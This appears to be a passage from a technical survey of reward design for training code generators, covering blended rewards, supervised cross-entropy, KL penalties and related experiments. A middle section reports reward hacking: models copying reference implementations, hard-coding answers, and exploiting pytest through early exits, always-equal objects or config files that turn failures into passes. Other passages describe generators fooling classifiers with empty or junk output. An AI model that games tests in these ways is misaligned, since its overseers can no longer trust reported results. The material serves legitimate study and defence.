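Wu and colleagues trained three generators and tested them on two benchmarks of security-related programming tasks. They measured safety (the share of programs without a vulnerability) and functionality (how well each program did its task). Their combined metric, the Effective Safety Rate, averages the functionality score over all tasks, counting insecure programs as zero.

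The table compares SecCoderX with SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a generator on secure code, and ProSec, which trains one to prefer secure programs to vulnerable ones. The figures are averages over the two benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Safety, Qwen 7B | Functionality, Qwen 7B | Combined, Qwen 7B | Combined, Qwen 3B | Combined, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 20.0 |
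| ProSec | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| SafeCoder | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| SecCoderX | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 21.9 |

SecCoderX raised the combined metric for every generator, by between 10% and 12% of its starting value, while SafeCoder and ProSec lowered it. SafeCoder and ProSec both mix general programming examples into their training data to protect functionality, but SecCoderX added none. SecCoderX also raised the larger Qwen model's score on HumanEval+, a test of ordinary programming, from 79.9% to 82.7%, while ProSec lowered it to 59.5% and SafeCoder to 62.1%.

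The combined metric improved less consistently when unit tests measured functionality. One of the two security benchmarks has no tests, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each program did its task. On the other benchmark, which has unit tests, the combined metric rose from 32.9% to 34.3% for the larger Qwen model but fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama.

Wu and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen model several times, removing one part of the reward each time. The table gives the change from the full method in percentage points.

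| Removed term | Safety | Functionality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

The length term was meant to prevent empty and truncated programs, but removing it made the code less safe. Wu and colleagues suggest that the term leads the generator to try small fixes close to the reference instead of unrelated programs.

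Removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 5.55 points but raised the combined metric by 0.54. The combined metric ignores insecure programs, so subtracting it from the functionality score gives the part of functionality that comes from insecure programs. That part fell from 20.5 to 14.4 points, so the entire net loss was in code that worked but was vulnerable. A user who plans to repair the vulnerabilities later might still value that code.

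The rise of 0.54 may also be chance, since removing the format term changed the combined metric by 0.61, and Wu and colleagues consider that term little more than a safeguard because these generators already format their code correctly. The ablation therefore gives good evidence that the similarity term preserves functionality, but little evidence about its effect on code that is both secure and functional.

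### The cost of rewarding similarity

A similarity term favours the generator's old solution, including its mistakes. Suppose the generator's program before training in the running example was C, which returns the mean. Under SecCoderX's formula, C has a similarity of 1 with itself and earns 8 points. If B has the same length but a similarity of 0.5, it earns 7. The generator would then learn to keep returning the mean. Incorrect reference programs are probably common, since the larger Qwen model's average functionality score was only 57% before training.

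Structural similarity can also miss an error. Because the comparison ignores function names, replacing a call to `min` with a call to `max` leaves the similarity at 1. Conversely, a good fix may need a different structure, which lowers its reward.

Using a known correct solution as the reference avoids rewarding the generator's old mistakes, but it still penalises other correct solutions. PPOCoder, an earlier system, combines a structural reward of this kind with test results. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the study that trained DiffuCoder with static checking, also tried similarity to a correct solution as the sole reward. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed its tests.

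| Reward | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a correct solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 60.2 |
| Share of tests passed | 53.9 | 14.9 | 60.8 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 61.7 |
| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 | 14.0 | 57.7 |
| Code has valid syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 58.3 |

On HumanEval, the similarity reward did much better than the test reward, but so did a reward that only checked whether the answer contained code in the right format. Most of the gain from similarity may therefore have nothing to do with resemblance to a correct program. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, similarity did slightly worse than tests. When Ouyang and colleagues grouped the training problems by difficulty, similarity was more useful on the easier ones and static checking was more reliable on the harder ones. One possible reason is that easy problems have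 fewer sensible solutions, so a correct program is more likely to look like the reference.

### Unit tests and how generators cheat them

Tests measure the specification more directly than length or structure does, but they can be too lenient or too strict. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites studies in which larger test suites exposed incorrect programs that the original suites had accepted. It also cites work on overly restrictive tests, which can reject valid solutions.

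Partial credit doesn't necessarily help a generator that can't yet pass every test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress towards a correct program. If no program in a group passes all the tests, the programs' updates point in different directions and tend to cancel out. In the running example, C passes three of the four tests, but it isn't three-quarters of the way to computing a median, because it adds the values up instead of finding the middle one.

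Generators can also learn to pass tests without solving the problem. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write kernels, it often copied or called the standard implementation they had supplied for comparison, so its output was correct even though it had not written a kernel. Since the small model rarely wrote a working kernel of its own, the copies were probably the only outputs in their groups with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation reinforced them strongly.

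Switching to the 32-billion-parameter model reduced the problem but did not remove it. On tasks that required combining several operations, the larger model rewrote the simple ones and left the compute-intensive ones to PyTorch, the library it was supposed to replace. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied three tricks that exploit pytest, a common testing tool for Python. A program can exit early with a code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. They trained four models on hard contest problems, using pytest's result as the main reward. A stricter checker, not used in training, called each function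 directly in a separate process and compared its output with the expected text.

When the prompt described the tricks, the pytest pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. In a second experiment, the prompt did not mention the tricks, but the models had previously trained on documents about the testing environment. All four again learned to cheat. Two of them had a strict pass rate above zero, but Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to programs that hard-code the expected answers, which the stricter checker also accepts.

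Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, created an even stronger incentive to cheat. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected answers were wrong, and gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hints about exiting early and hard-coding answers. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost 100% of the time by the end of training. It also became more likely to behave badly in unrelated situations, such as one where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Neither study measures how common cheating is in ordinary training, because the models had information about the tricks and the tasks were very hard or impossible. The kernel experiments are better evidence that cheating can arise without such help.

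Stricter checkers can block known tricks, and random test inputs make hard-coded answers less useful. A trainer could also use a language model to detect cheating, but this adds another classifier with its own errors. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained cheating, drawn from 54 categories of it. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested in January 2026, had an F1 of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

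### Predicting correctness without running the code

A learned model of correctness can replace tests or add detail to their results. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one for software agents, which are language models that fix problems in real code projects over many steps. Their model reads the full record of an agent's work and estimates the probability that the fix is correct. They add this estimate to a reward from tests:

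- 1 + estimate, if the fix passes the tests
- 0 + estimate, if it fails them
- −0.5 + estimate, if the agent did not finish

The estimate is between 0 and 1, so a failing fix can at best tie with a passing one. When every attempt at a problem fails, the estimate still ranks them. Because it estimates correctness, it should favour the attempts closest to working, whereas a vulnerability score favours empty code.

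On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems, the agent solved 54.8% after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests alone. With the estimate alone, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the combined reward. The table shows results on two other benchmarks, including one for a correctness model with poorly calibrated estimates. When a well-calibrated model gives fixes a 0.9 probability of being correct, for example, 90% of them are correct.

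| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and estimate | 22.4 | 32.5 |
| Estimate alone | 20.4 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated estimate alone | 12.0 | 15.0 |

A correctness model can be good at choosing among finished fixes but bad as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when they picked the best of several attempts. When the two were used as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The failed version was worse at separating correct fixes from incorrect ones across the whole range of attempts, and its calibration error was about three times as large. We cannot tell from this comparison which of these two weaknesses caused the collapse.

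Zhu and colleagues had better results with a learned reward alone, on programming contest problems. Training on scores from their reward model, CodeScaler, beat training on test results, by a larger margin with a 14-billion-parameter generator (43.4% against 39.1% on average) than with an 8-billion-parameter one. With CodeScaler, adding 20,000 machine-written problems without tests to the original 24,000 raised the smaller generator's average from 38.6% to 39.6%. On the same enlarged set, training with a general-purpose reward model collapsed as answers became extremely long, and training with an earlier reward model for code made the generator steadily worse.

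Two features probably explain part of the difference. First, CodeScaler's reward includes a gate for valid code. An answer gets zero reward unless it contains exactly one code block with valid syntax. If it does, the reward is ln(1 + e^r), which is always positive, where r is the reward model's unbounded score. Adding this gate to the general-purpose reward model raised the generator's average from 29.3% to 32.0%. CodeScaler with the same gate reached 38.6%, so most of its advantage came from the reward model.

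Second, Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler on programs that the kind of generator it scores had written during reinforcement learning. They added solutions to other problems as negative examples, so that CodeScaler had to use the prompt. Given one correct and one incorrect program from the reinforcement learning run, it scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time.

Learned correctness models still depend on tests for their training labels. When Zhu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests, the generator's average fell from 38.6% to 37.9%. They also trained a reward model on labels from machine-written tests instead of carefully checked ones. A generator trained with that reward model solved 11.6% of CodeForces benchmark problems, compared with 16.0% for one trained with the original.

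## How the supervised cross-entropy term works, and how it differs from a KL penalty

Blended rewards only score programs that the generator has written. Supervised cross-entropy adds training on reference solutions paired with the prompts they answer. It is a separate term in the training loss, so it leaves the classifier's score unchanged and doesn't need tests.

### The combined loss and its gradient

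A trainer who uses both signals minimises

L(θ) = −E[ r(x, y) ] + λ · E[ −log pθ(y* | x) ]

The first average is over prompts and the programs y that the generator writes for them. The second is over pairs of a prompt and a reference program y*. The weight λ sets how much the references count relative to the reward.

For one prompt, the average reward is Σy pθ(y | x) r(x, y). A program's reward does not depend on θ, so only pθ changes, and ∇pθ equals pθ · ∇ log pθ. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1. This turns the reward into the advantage A. The second term is already a log-probability, so the full gradient is

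∇L(θ) = −E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log pθ(y | x) ] − λ · E[ ∇ log pθ(y* | x) ]

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the new term makes the reference more likely whatever rewards the sampled programs received.

The reference program's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token contributes its own correction. At each position, the generator computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is that token's probability minus 1. This derivative is −0.99 for a correct token with probability 0.01 and −0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so the corrections are largest where the generator gives the reference token the lowest probability. By contrast, a classifier's score for a whole program gives all its tokens the same advantage.

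The supervised term also depends on the prompt, even if the classifier gets only the code as input, because each prompt comes with its own reference code. For example, a request for a median comes with a median function.

When all the samples for a prompt get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from them, but the prompt's reference still provides a gradient. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO for mathematical reasoning, discards prompts like this and samples more until the batch is full. With a supervised term, a discarded prompt could still contribute through its reference.

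A related problem arises when the generator almost never writes the correct answer. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) analyses a reward of 1 for producing the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the generator produces it with probability P, the average reward is P, and its gradient is P · ∇ log P. This is the supervised gradient multiplied by P, so at one success in a thousand it is a thousand times weaker. In an idealised model of training, P grows at a rate proportional to P² under the reward and to P under the supervised loss. The time to reach a fixed success rate from a small starting value p0 is then proportional to 1/p0 under the reward and log(1/p0) under the supervised loss. If p0 falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, training takes a thousand times longer under the reward but only twice as long under the supervised loss.

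With cross-entropy, the model learns mistakes in the references just as quickly. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the answers in a set of financial questions, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points with the pure likelihood loss and by less than one point with a loss partway between likelihood and reward.

### One reference program in the running example

Suppose A, the plain median function, is the only reference, the reward is the raw score, and there is no KL penalty. B and C are not references and score below the empty program D, so the best generator never writes them. If it writes A with probability a and D otherwise, it maximises

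0.70a + 0.99(1 − a) + λ log a

The derivative is −0.29 + λ/a, which is zero when a = λ/0.29. With λ = 0.1, the generator writes A 34% of the time and D 66% of the time. When λ is 0.29 or more, it writes only A.

Without the supervised term, the model would write D every time, so 34% is an improvement, but the starting model met the specification 70% of the time. The supervised loss keeps some probability on A because the loss grows without limit as a approaches zero. It doesn't change D's reward, which is still the highest, so all the remaining probability goes to D.

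B disappears even though it is correct and scores higher than A. If the references are split equally between A and B and λ stays at 0.1, the optimum is 17% A, 26% B and 56% D. A varied set of references therefore preserves more correct solutions.

The value of λ needed to eliminate D equals the difference between D's score and the reference's, so it varies between prompts. If the prompt asks for a mean and C is the reference, λ = 0.09 is enough. Raw scores differ by at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough for any prompt with a single reference. But at that value the generator writes only the references, and the classifier has no influence.

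The scale of the reward matters too. With the log-odds as the reward, the gap between D and A is about 3.7, and λ = 0.1 protects less than 3% for A. GRPO's normalisation also weakens the supervised term. When the generator writes only A and D, the standard deviation of the score is 0.29 · √(a(1 − a)). Dividing by it cancels the 0.29, and with large groups training settles where 1/√(a(1 − a)) = λ/a, or

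a = λ² / (1 + λ²)

This is 1% at λ = 0.1 and 50% at λ = 1, however far apart the two scores are. A λ taken from a system with unnormalised rewards may therefore be far too small for GRPO.

These numbers are only a guide, because a real generator uses the same parameters for all prompts and does not store a separate probability for each program. Training on A also raises the probability of similar code, which may help B, and makes the generator less likely to end a function before writing a body. Some of these effects should carry over to prompts that have no reference. But if the classifier rewards empty functions on thousands of other prompts, the resulting updates can make A less likely on this prompt.

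### Reference data and the starting model as anchors

A KL penalty measures distance from the starting model p0, while the supervised loss measures distance from the reference data. They also measure it in opposite directions. Let q(y | x) be the distribution of reference programs. Then

average cross-entropy = −Σy q(y | x) log pθ(y | x) = KL(q, pθ) + a constant

KL penalty = β · KL(pθ, p0)

The constant is the entropy of the references, which training can't change. Papers call the first divergence forward, because it averages over the data, and the second reverse, because it averages over the generator's own outputs. The forward divergence becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to something in the references, but the generator's outputs don't add to it directly. The reverse divergence is large if the generator often writes something the starting model rarely writes, but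 it stays moderate if the generator drops some of the starting model's outputs.

The two safeguards therefore deal with different failures. Before its retraining, the detector gave program E, which contains the `eval` call, a score of 0.995, and the starting model wrote E about once in 10,000 attempts. The KL penalty for always writing E would be log(10,000), or 9.2, times β. With β = 0.1, this cancels most of the score, and the optimal generator writes E only about 0.05% of the time. With the supervised loss alone and λ = 0.1, E would replace D and make up 66% of the output. The KL penalty is less useful against D because the starting model already writes D 5% of the time, so the penalty for always writing it is only 3.0 times β.

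The table shows the optimum for programs A to D, with E left out and the raw score as the reward.

| Safeguard | A | B | C | D | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised loss on A, λ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

The KL penalty keeps both B, which is correct, and C, which is wrong, because the starting model writes both. In this example, using both safeguards works better than using either alone, but still worse than the starting model's 0.70.

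If the starting model is poor, a KL penalty preserves its mistakes and slows learning. A model that always writes A incurs a penalty of 0.69β if the starting model writes A half the time, and 6.9β if it writes A once in a thousand attempts. The supervised loss doesn't depend on the starting model, but it needs references, and the trained model learns any errors in them. A KL penalty applies to every prompt, with or without a reference, but requires running a second copy of the model.

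In practice, the KL penalty and the cross-entropy term often have overlapping effects. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the fixed model in the KL penalty has often already had supervised training, in which case the penalty keeps the generator close to a model of the references. According to the textbook, trainers usually penalize each sampled token by β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, and add the classifier's score only at the end. The KL penalty therefore also provides a signal for each token, but for the tokens the generator sampled rather than the reference tokens that cross-entropy uses.

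The direction of the divergence also determines which targets a trainer can use. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as β falls towards zero, the KL-regularised optimum for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the starting model restricted to passing outputs. It adds that training can't reach this distribution by minimising the reverse divergence from it. That divergence is infinite if the generator gives any probability to a failing output, and a language model gives some probability to every output. Korbak and colleagues could aim for such a distribution directly because they used the forward divergence.

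Popov and Kudinov (2018), in *Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator*, added the two directions together, measuring both against the training text. They estimated the reverse part with a discriminator trained once in advance. On a standard collection of news text, the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average cross-entropy per word, fell slightly, from 52.45 to 52.12. The method depends on a good discriminator, but in a test on artificial data, the discriminator estimated one word's probability at about one in a million when the true value was about one in a thousand.

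At λ = 1, the combined loss equals the same sum plus a constant if the reward is an ideal discriminator's log-odds, because the average of that reward is minus the reverse divergence from the references. The reward and the supervised term are then optimized by the same model. With a vulnerability detector they generally are not, and λ sets the compromise between them.

### When to apply the supervised loss

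The weight of the supervised loss can change during training. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes most existing schedules with one formula, which weights the supervised loss by μ and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − μ. This is the combined loss with λ = μ/(1 − μ).

| Schedule | Weight μ on the supervised loss |
|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 1 at first, then 0 |
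| Joint | The same throughout |
| Alternating | Switches between 1 and 0 repeatedly |
| Annealed | Starts high and falls gradually |
| Adaptive | Depends on how well the generator is doing |

**Warm-up only.** Lin and Ie's analysis explains why supervised training usually comes first. It quickly makes rare correct answers common enough to sample, and the reinforcement learning that follows does not keep fitting errors in the references. It is hard to know when to stop the supervised training. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a study of mathematical problems in signal processing, the loss on unseen examples fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71, while the training loss kept falling. The study started reinforcement learning from an intermediate checkpoint because a model that fits the references' patterns too closely explores less.

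A short warm-up can also lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model with a very different style. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for the Qwen model's own. The Qwen model's accuracy first fell, then rose above its original level, then slipped as the model overfitted.

After the warm-up ends, the references no longer affect the gradient. In the running example, the optimum is again to write D every time, so a warm-up gives the generator a better starting point but doesn't stop training from moving it away from there.

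The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several methods that combine the supervised and reinforcement learning losses. UFT adds the log-likelihood of the references to the reinforcement learning objective. SRFT also applies reinforcement learning to the references, and sets some of the weights according to how uncertain the model is. Zhang and colleagues tried constant values of the weight μ between 0.02 and 0.5. All of these values did worse than a falling weight, and the larger ones did worse than reinforcement learning alone. The researchers suggest that a constant weight keeps pulling the model between its own way of solving problems and the expert's.

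*Learning What to Learn* (2026) alternates between supervised and GRPO stages on school mathematics problems, with a small KL penalty of 0.001 in the GRPO stages. TRAPO, another method in the survey, interleaves the two within each training example and limits the size of the supervised gradients.

Zhang and colleagues' CHORD method anneals μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then holds it there. On a set of competition problems, this version reached 60.8%, compared with 58.4% for their best warm-up followed by reinforcement learning. Their reward checked the answer, which itself favours correct solutions, so a low final weight did little harm. It might do more harm when the reward is a classifier's score. In the running example, a final μ of 0.05 protects only 18% for A.

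**Adaptive.** The survey's examples include HPT, which adjusts both weights according to current performance, and Annealed-RLVR, which brings supervised training back when accuracy is very low. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that sets μ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero once the reward is above the threshold. It worked but needed a lot of tuning. Such a rule would be risky with a classifier's score as the only reward, because the average reward rises when the generator exploits the classifier, so the supervised loss would disappear as the programs got worse. A safer rule would depend on a measure other than the reward, such as test results on a separate set of problems.

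CHORD also has a version that keeps μ at 0.1 and weights each reference token by p(1 − p), where p is the generator's current probability for that token. The weight is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Tokens the generator already predicts with high probability therefore have little effect, as do very unlikely tokens, which might disrupt patterns it has already learned. This version did better than annealing μ without these weights on most of the benchmarks.

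However, this weighting could remove the protection that cross-entropy provides against a misleading classifier. If each program in the running example counts as a single token, the weighted loss contributes λ(1 − a) to the derivative instead of λ/a. At λ = 0.1, this contribution never exceeds 0.1, which is too small to balance the score gap of 0.29, so A disappears completely. The ordinary loss prevents this because its contribution keeps growing as the reference becomes rarer.

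### A theoretical case for the supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a supervised loss from the problem of reward-model error. They start from a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of answers. Many reward models may fit these comparisons about equally well and still disagree about answers unlike those in the data. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the generator p that does best against the least favourable reward model:

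maxp minr { η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y*) ] − ηβ · KL(p, p0) + loss(r) }

Here y is the generator's answer, y* is a reference answer, and loss(r) measures how badly the reward model r fits the comparisons. The inner minimisation selects a reward model that fits the comparisons but rates the generator's answers as low as possible relative to the references, so an answer can't score well merely because the comparisons contain no evidence against it.

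The supervised loss appears when they simplify this expression:

1. Under certain conditions, the minimum and maximum can change places, so that the generator is chosen after the reward model.
2. For a given r, the best generator is then the KL-regularised optimum, pr(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and the best value of the average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[ pr(y)/p0(y) ] + β log Z. Putting this into −r(x, y*) cancels β log Z and leaves −β log pr(y* | x), plus a constant.

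The resulting loss is ηβ times the supervised cross-entropy, plus the loss on the comparisons. When the reward is written in terms of the generator, the comparison loss is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. DPO trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

In a small example, there are three possible answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, so a generator that writes a half the time and c half the time has the same DPO loss as one that always writes a. Adding the supervised term, −log p(a), makes always writing a the only optimum. DPO already includes a form of KL regularisation, but its weight β only changes the size of the update from each comparison, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas the supervised term also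 changes the direction.

They prove that, with N comparisons, the true reward of the resulting generator falls short of a competing generator's by at most a constant divided by √N, so four times as much data halves the bound. In the theorem, η and β are each proportional to 1/√N, so the weight on the supervised loss, which is their product, falls as 1/N.

The theorem has four main assumptions. The true reward must be bounded and belong to the set of reward models under consideration. The comparisons must cover the kinds of answers that the competing generator writes. The set of reward models must be regular enough that the minimum and maximum can be swapped, for example by being compact and convex. The objective must keep its KL term, because step 2 depends on it. The theory therefore supports adding a supervised loss to a KL penalty, not replacing the penalty with it.

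Training on a code classifier's score differs from this setting in three ways. The classifier is usually fixed, so the calculation doesn't involve a least favourable reward model. The generator also keeps producing new programs that the original data do not cover. Finally, a classifier that sees only the code can't represent a true reward that depends on the prompt, which violates the first assumption. The argument therefore applies to reward hacking but not to specification drift. The supervised loss helps with specification drift because the references follow their prompts.

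### The case against cross-entropy

Le and colleagues included cross-entropy in CodeRL's fine-tuning to keep the code generator near its starting point. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong way to do so, because matching reference tokens for too long leads the generator to memorise its training problems. Their system, PPOCoder, instead adds a KL penalty at every token to its rewards for structure and for compiler or test results.

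Their main evidence comes from two versions of the same 770-million-parameter CodeT5 model, one trained with CodeRL and the other with PPOCoder. Both were trained on APPS, a set of programming problems, and then tested on MBPP, a set of shorter problems, without further training.

| Test | CodeRL | PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, one attempt | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| APPS, five attempts | 3.51 | 3.56 |
| MBPP, 80 attempts | 63.0 | 68.2 |

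The figures are the percentage of problems solved. The two systems are nearly equal on the kind of problem they trained on, and PPOCoder is 5.2 points better on the new kind. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the systems. PPOCoder uses PPO, while CodeRL uses a simpler policy-gradient method, and Shojaee and colleagues give this as a second reason for the gap. The rewards also differ. No experiment replaces cross-entropy with a KL penalty while keeping everything else the same.

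CodeRL's result is also hard to reconcile with severe memorisation. CodeRL solved 63.0% of the MBPP problems without training on them, about twice as many as the same CodeT5 model fine-tuned on MBPP (32.4%). PPOCoder also used cross-entropy, in supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so its comparison with CodeRL is about whether to continue the supervised loss after a warm-up.

The evidence that the KL penalty helps is more direct. When Shojaee and colleagues trained a model to translate Java into Python and rewarded it only for whether its code compiled, adding the penalty clearly raised the share of programs that compiled. In another experiment, their model, PPOCoder, filled in the missing ends of Python functions. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share that exactly matched the original stayed at 42.6%, so the model had not switched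 to trivial code. They credit the KL penalty for this kind of stability, but the reward for structural similarity probably contributed too.

The risk of memorisation should depend on the number of references and how often training repeats them. Training for many passes over a few thousand problems is much riskier than training for one pass over a large set. Taking new references from a wide range of prompts reduces the risk while keeping the supervised signal.

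### Whether to drop the KL penalty

Many recent systems for mathematics and code omit the KL penalty. The usual reason, given in *DAPO*, is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty restricts it unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of CHORD for a similar reason. Neither paper measures the effect of removing the penalty by itself. *DAPO* reports that its techniques raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, but its breakdown of the gain has no entry for the KL penalty.

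*DAPO* drops the KL penalty. It also computes its reward by checking the final answer with a rule, because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. Its argument for dropping the penalty therefore depends on the reward staying accurate as the model changes, and a classifier's score often becomes less accurate.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested both kinds of reward on the same school mathematics problems. One reward was an exact check, and the other came from a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives test accuracy for two sizes of Qwen model. The last column shows results for their proposed alternative to the KL penalty.

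| Reward and model size | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty reduced accuracy for the smaller model and made almost no difference for the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a safeguard and rose to 55.5% with the penalty. The smaller model learned to write extra brackets and formatting tags that confused the judge. In a separate experiment with a learned reward model for chat, the KL penalty raised the win rate at all three model sizes, for example from 44.2% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

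A classifier for code is much more like the judge than the exact check, so the case for dropping the penalty does not apply to it. It may have even less information than the judge, which was given the correct answer and still failed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a similar collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to verify mathematical answers. The generator learned to produce a single opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text, that the verifier accepted as a correct answer.

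A KL penalty can still be needed when the reward comes from tests or rules. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training on spatial questions about videos easily collapsed without the penalty, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that this may be specific to such questions.

The KL penalty was not the best safeguard in any row of Ackermann and colleagues' table. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients of the average reward, which steers training towards parameters where small changes barely affect the reward. The idea is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks, where one odd arrangement of brackets scores highly but similar answers do not. Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularisation allows the generator to move far from its starting point. But Ackermann and colleagues caution that it could favour a wrong answer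 if the reward around it is flat. An empty function might be one, since a vulnerability detector may give nearly all trivial programs about the same high score.

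## What experiments with the combined objective found

To measure what a supervised cross-entropy term contributes, researchers have to train the same generator with and without it and change nothing else. Harer and colleagues did this for code repair, and Le and colleagues did it for code generation. Most other experiments changed several parts of the training at once or kept the term in every run. These experiments can show whether a combination worked, but not how much cross-entropy contributed.

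### Repairing vulnerable code with a discriminator

In Harer and colleagues' system, the generator reads a vulnerable function and writes a repaired version. A discriminator learns to tell these outputs from real functions without vulnerabilities, and its gradient passes directly into the generator instead of through a reward. The discriminator doesn't receive the vulnerable function, so it can give a good score to clean code unrelated to the input.

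Harer and colleagues therefore added a cross-entropy term with weight λ:

generator's loss = loss from the discriminator + λ · E[ −log pθ(x | x) ]

Here x is a function that is already correct, and the supervised term is the cross-entropy of reproducing x unchanged. Since x is also the reference output, nobody has to write repairs. A generator that has learned to leave correct code alone should also keep the correct parts of a faulty function.

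The first experiment tested the term on sorting. The generator received 20 different numbers in ascending order, except that some neighbours had been swapped, and had to restore the order. An output can be in ascending order and still contain the wrong numbers, so it is easy to tell a valid output from the right one. The code experiment used SATE IV, a collection of synthetic C and C++ functions, and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many short runs of tokens an output shares with known repairs.

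| Training | Sorting, right answer (%) | Sorting, any ascending sequence (%) | Code repair, paired data (BLEU) | Code repair, unpaired data (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 82.8 | 96.9 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| Discriminator and cross-entropy | 98.9 | 99.6 | 85.7 | 79.2 |
| Discriminator and token counts | 99.3 | 99.7 | 86.2 | 79.5 |
| Discriminator, gradual length | 81.5 | 98.0 | 88.3 | 81.1 |
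| Discriminator and cross-entropy, gradual length | 96.2 | 98.0 | 89.9 | 81.5 |
| Discriminator and token counts, gradual length | 98.2 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 81.3 |
| Supervised training on pairs | 99.7 | 99.8 | 96.3 | – |

The "gradual length" versions began with only the start of each sequence and used more of it as training went on. The paired data include each vulnerable function and its repair, but only the supervised model used the pairing. The unpaired data include only one of the two and are half as large.

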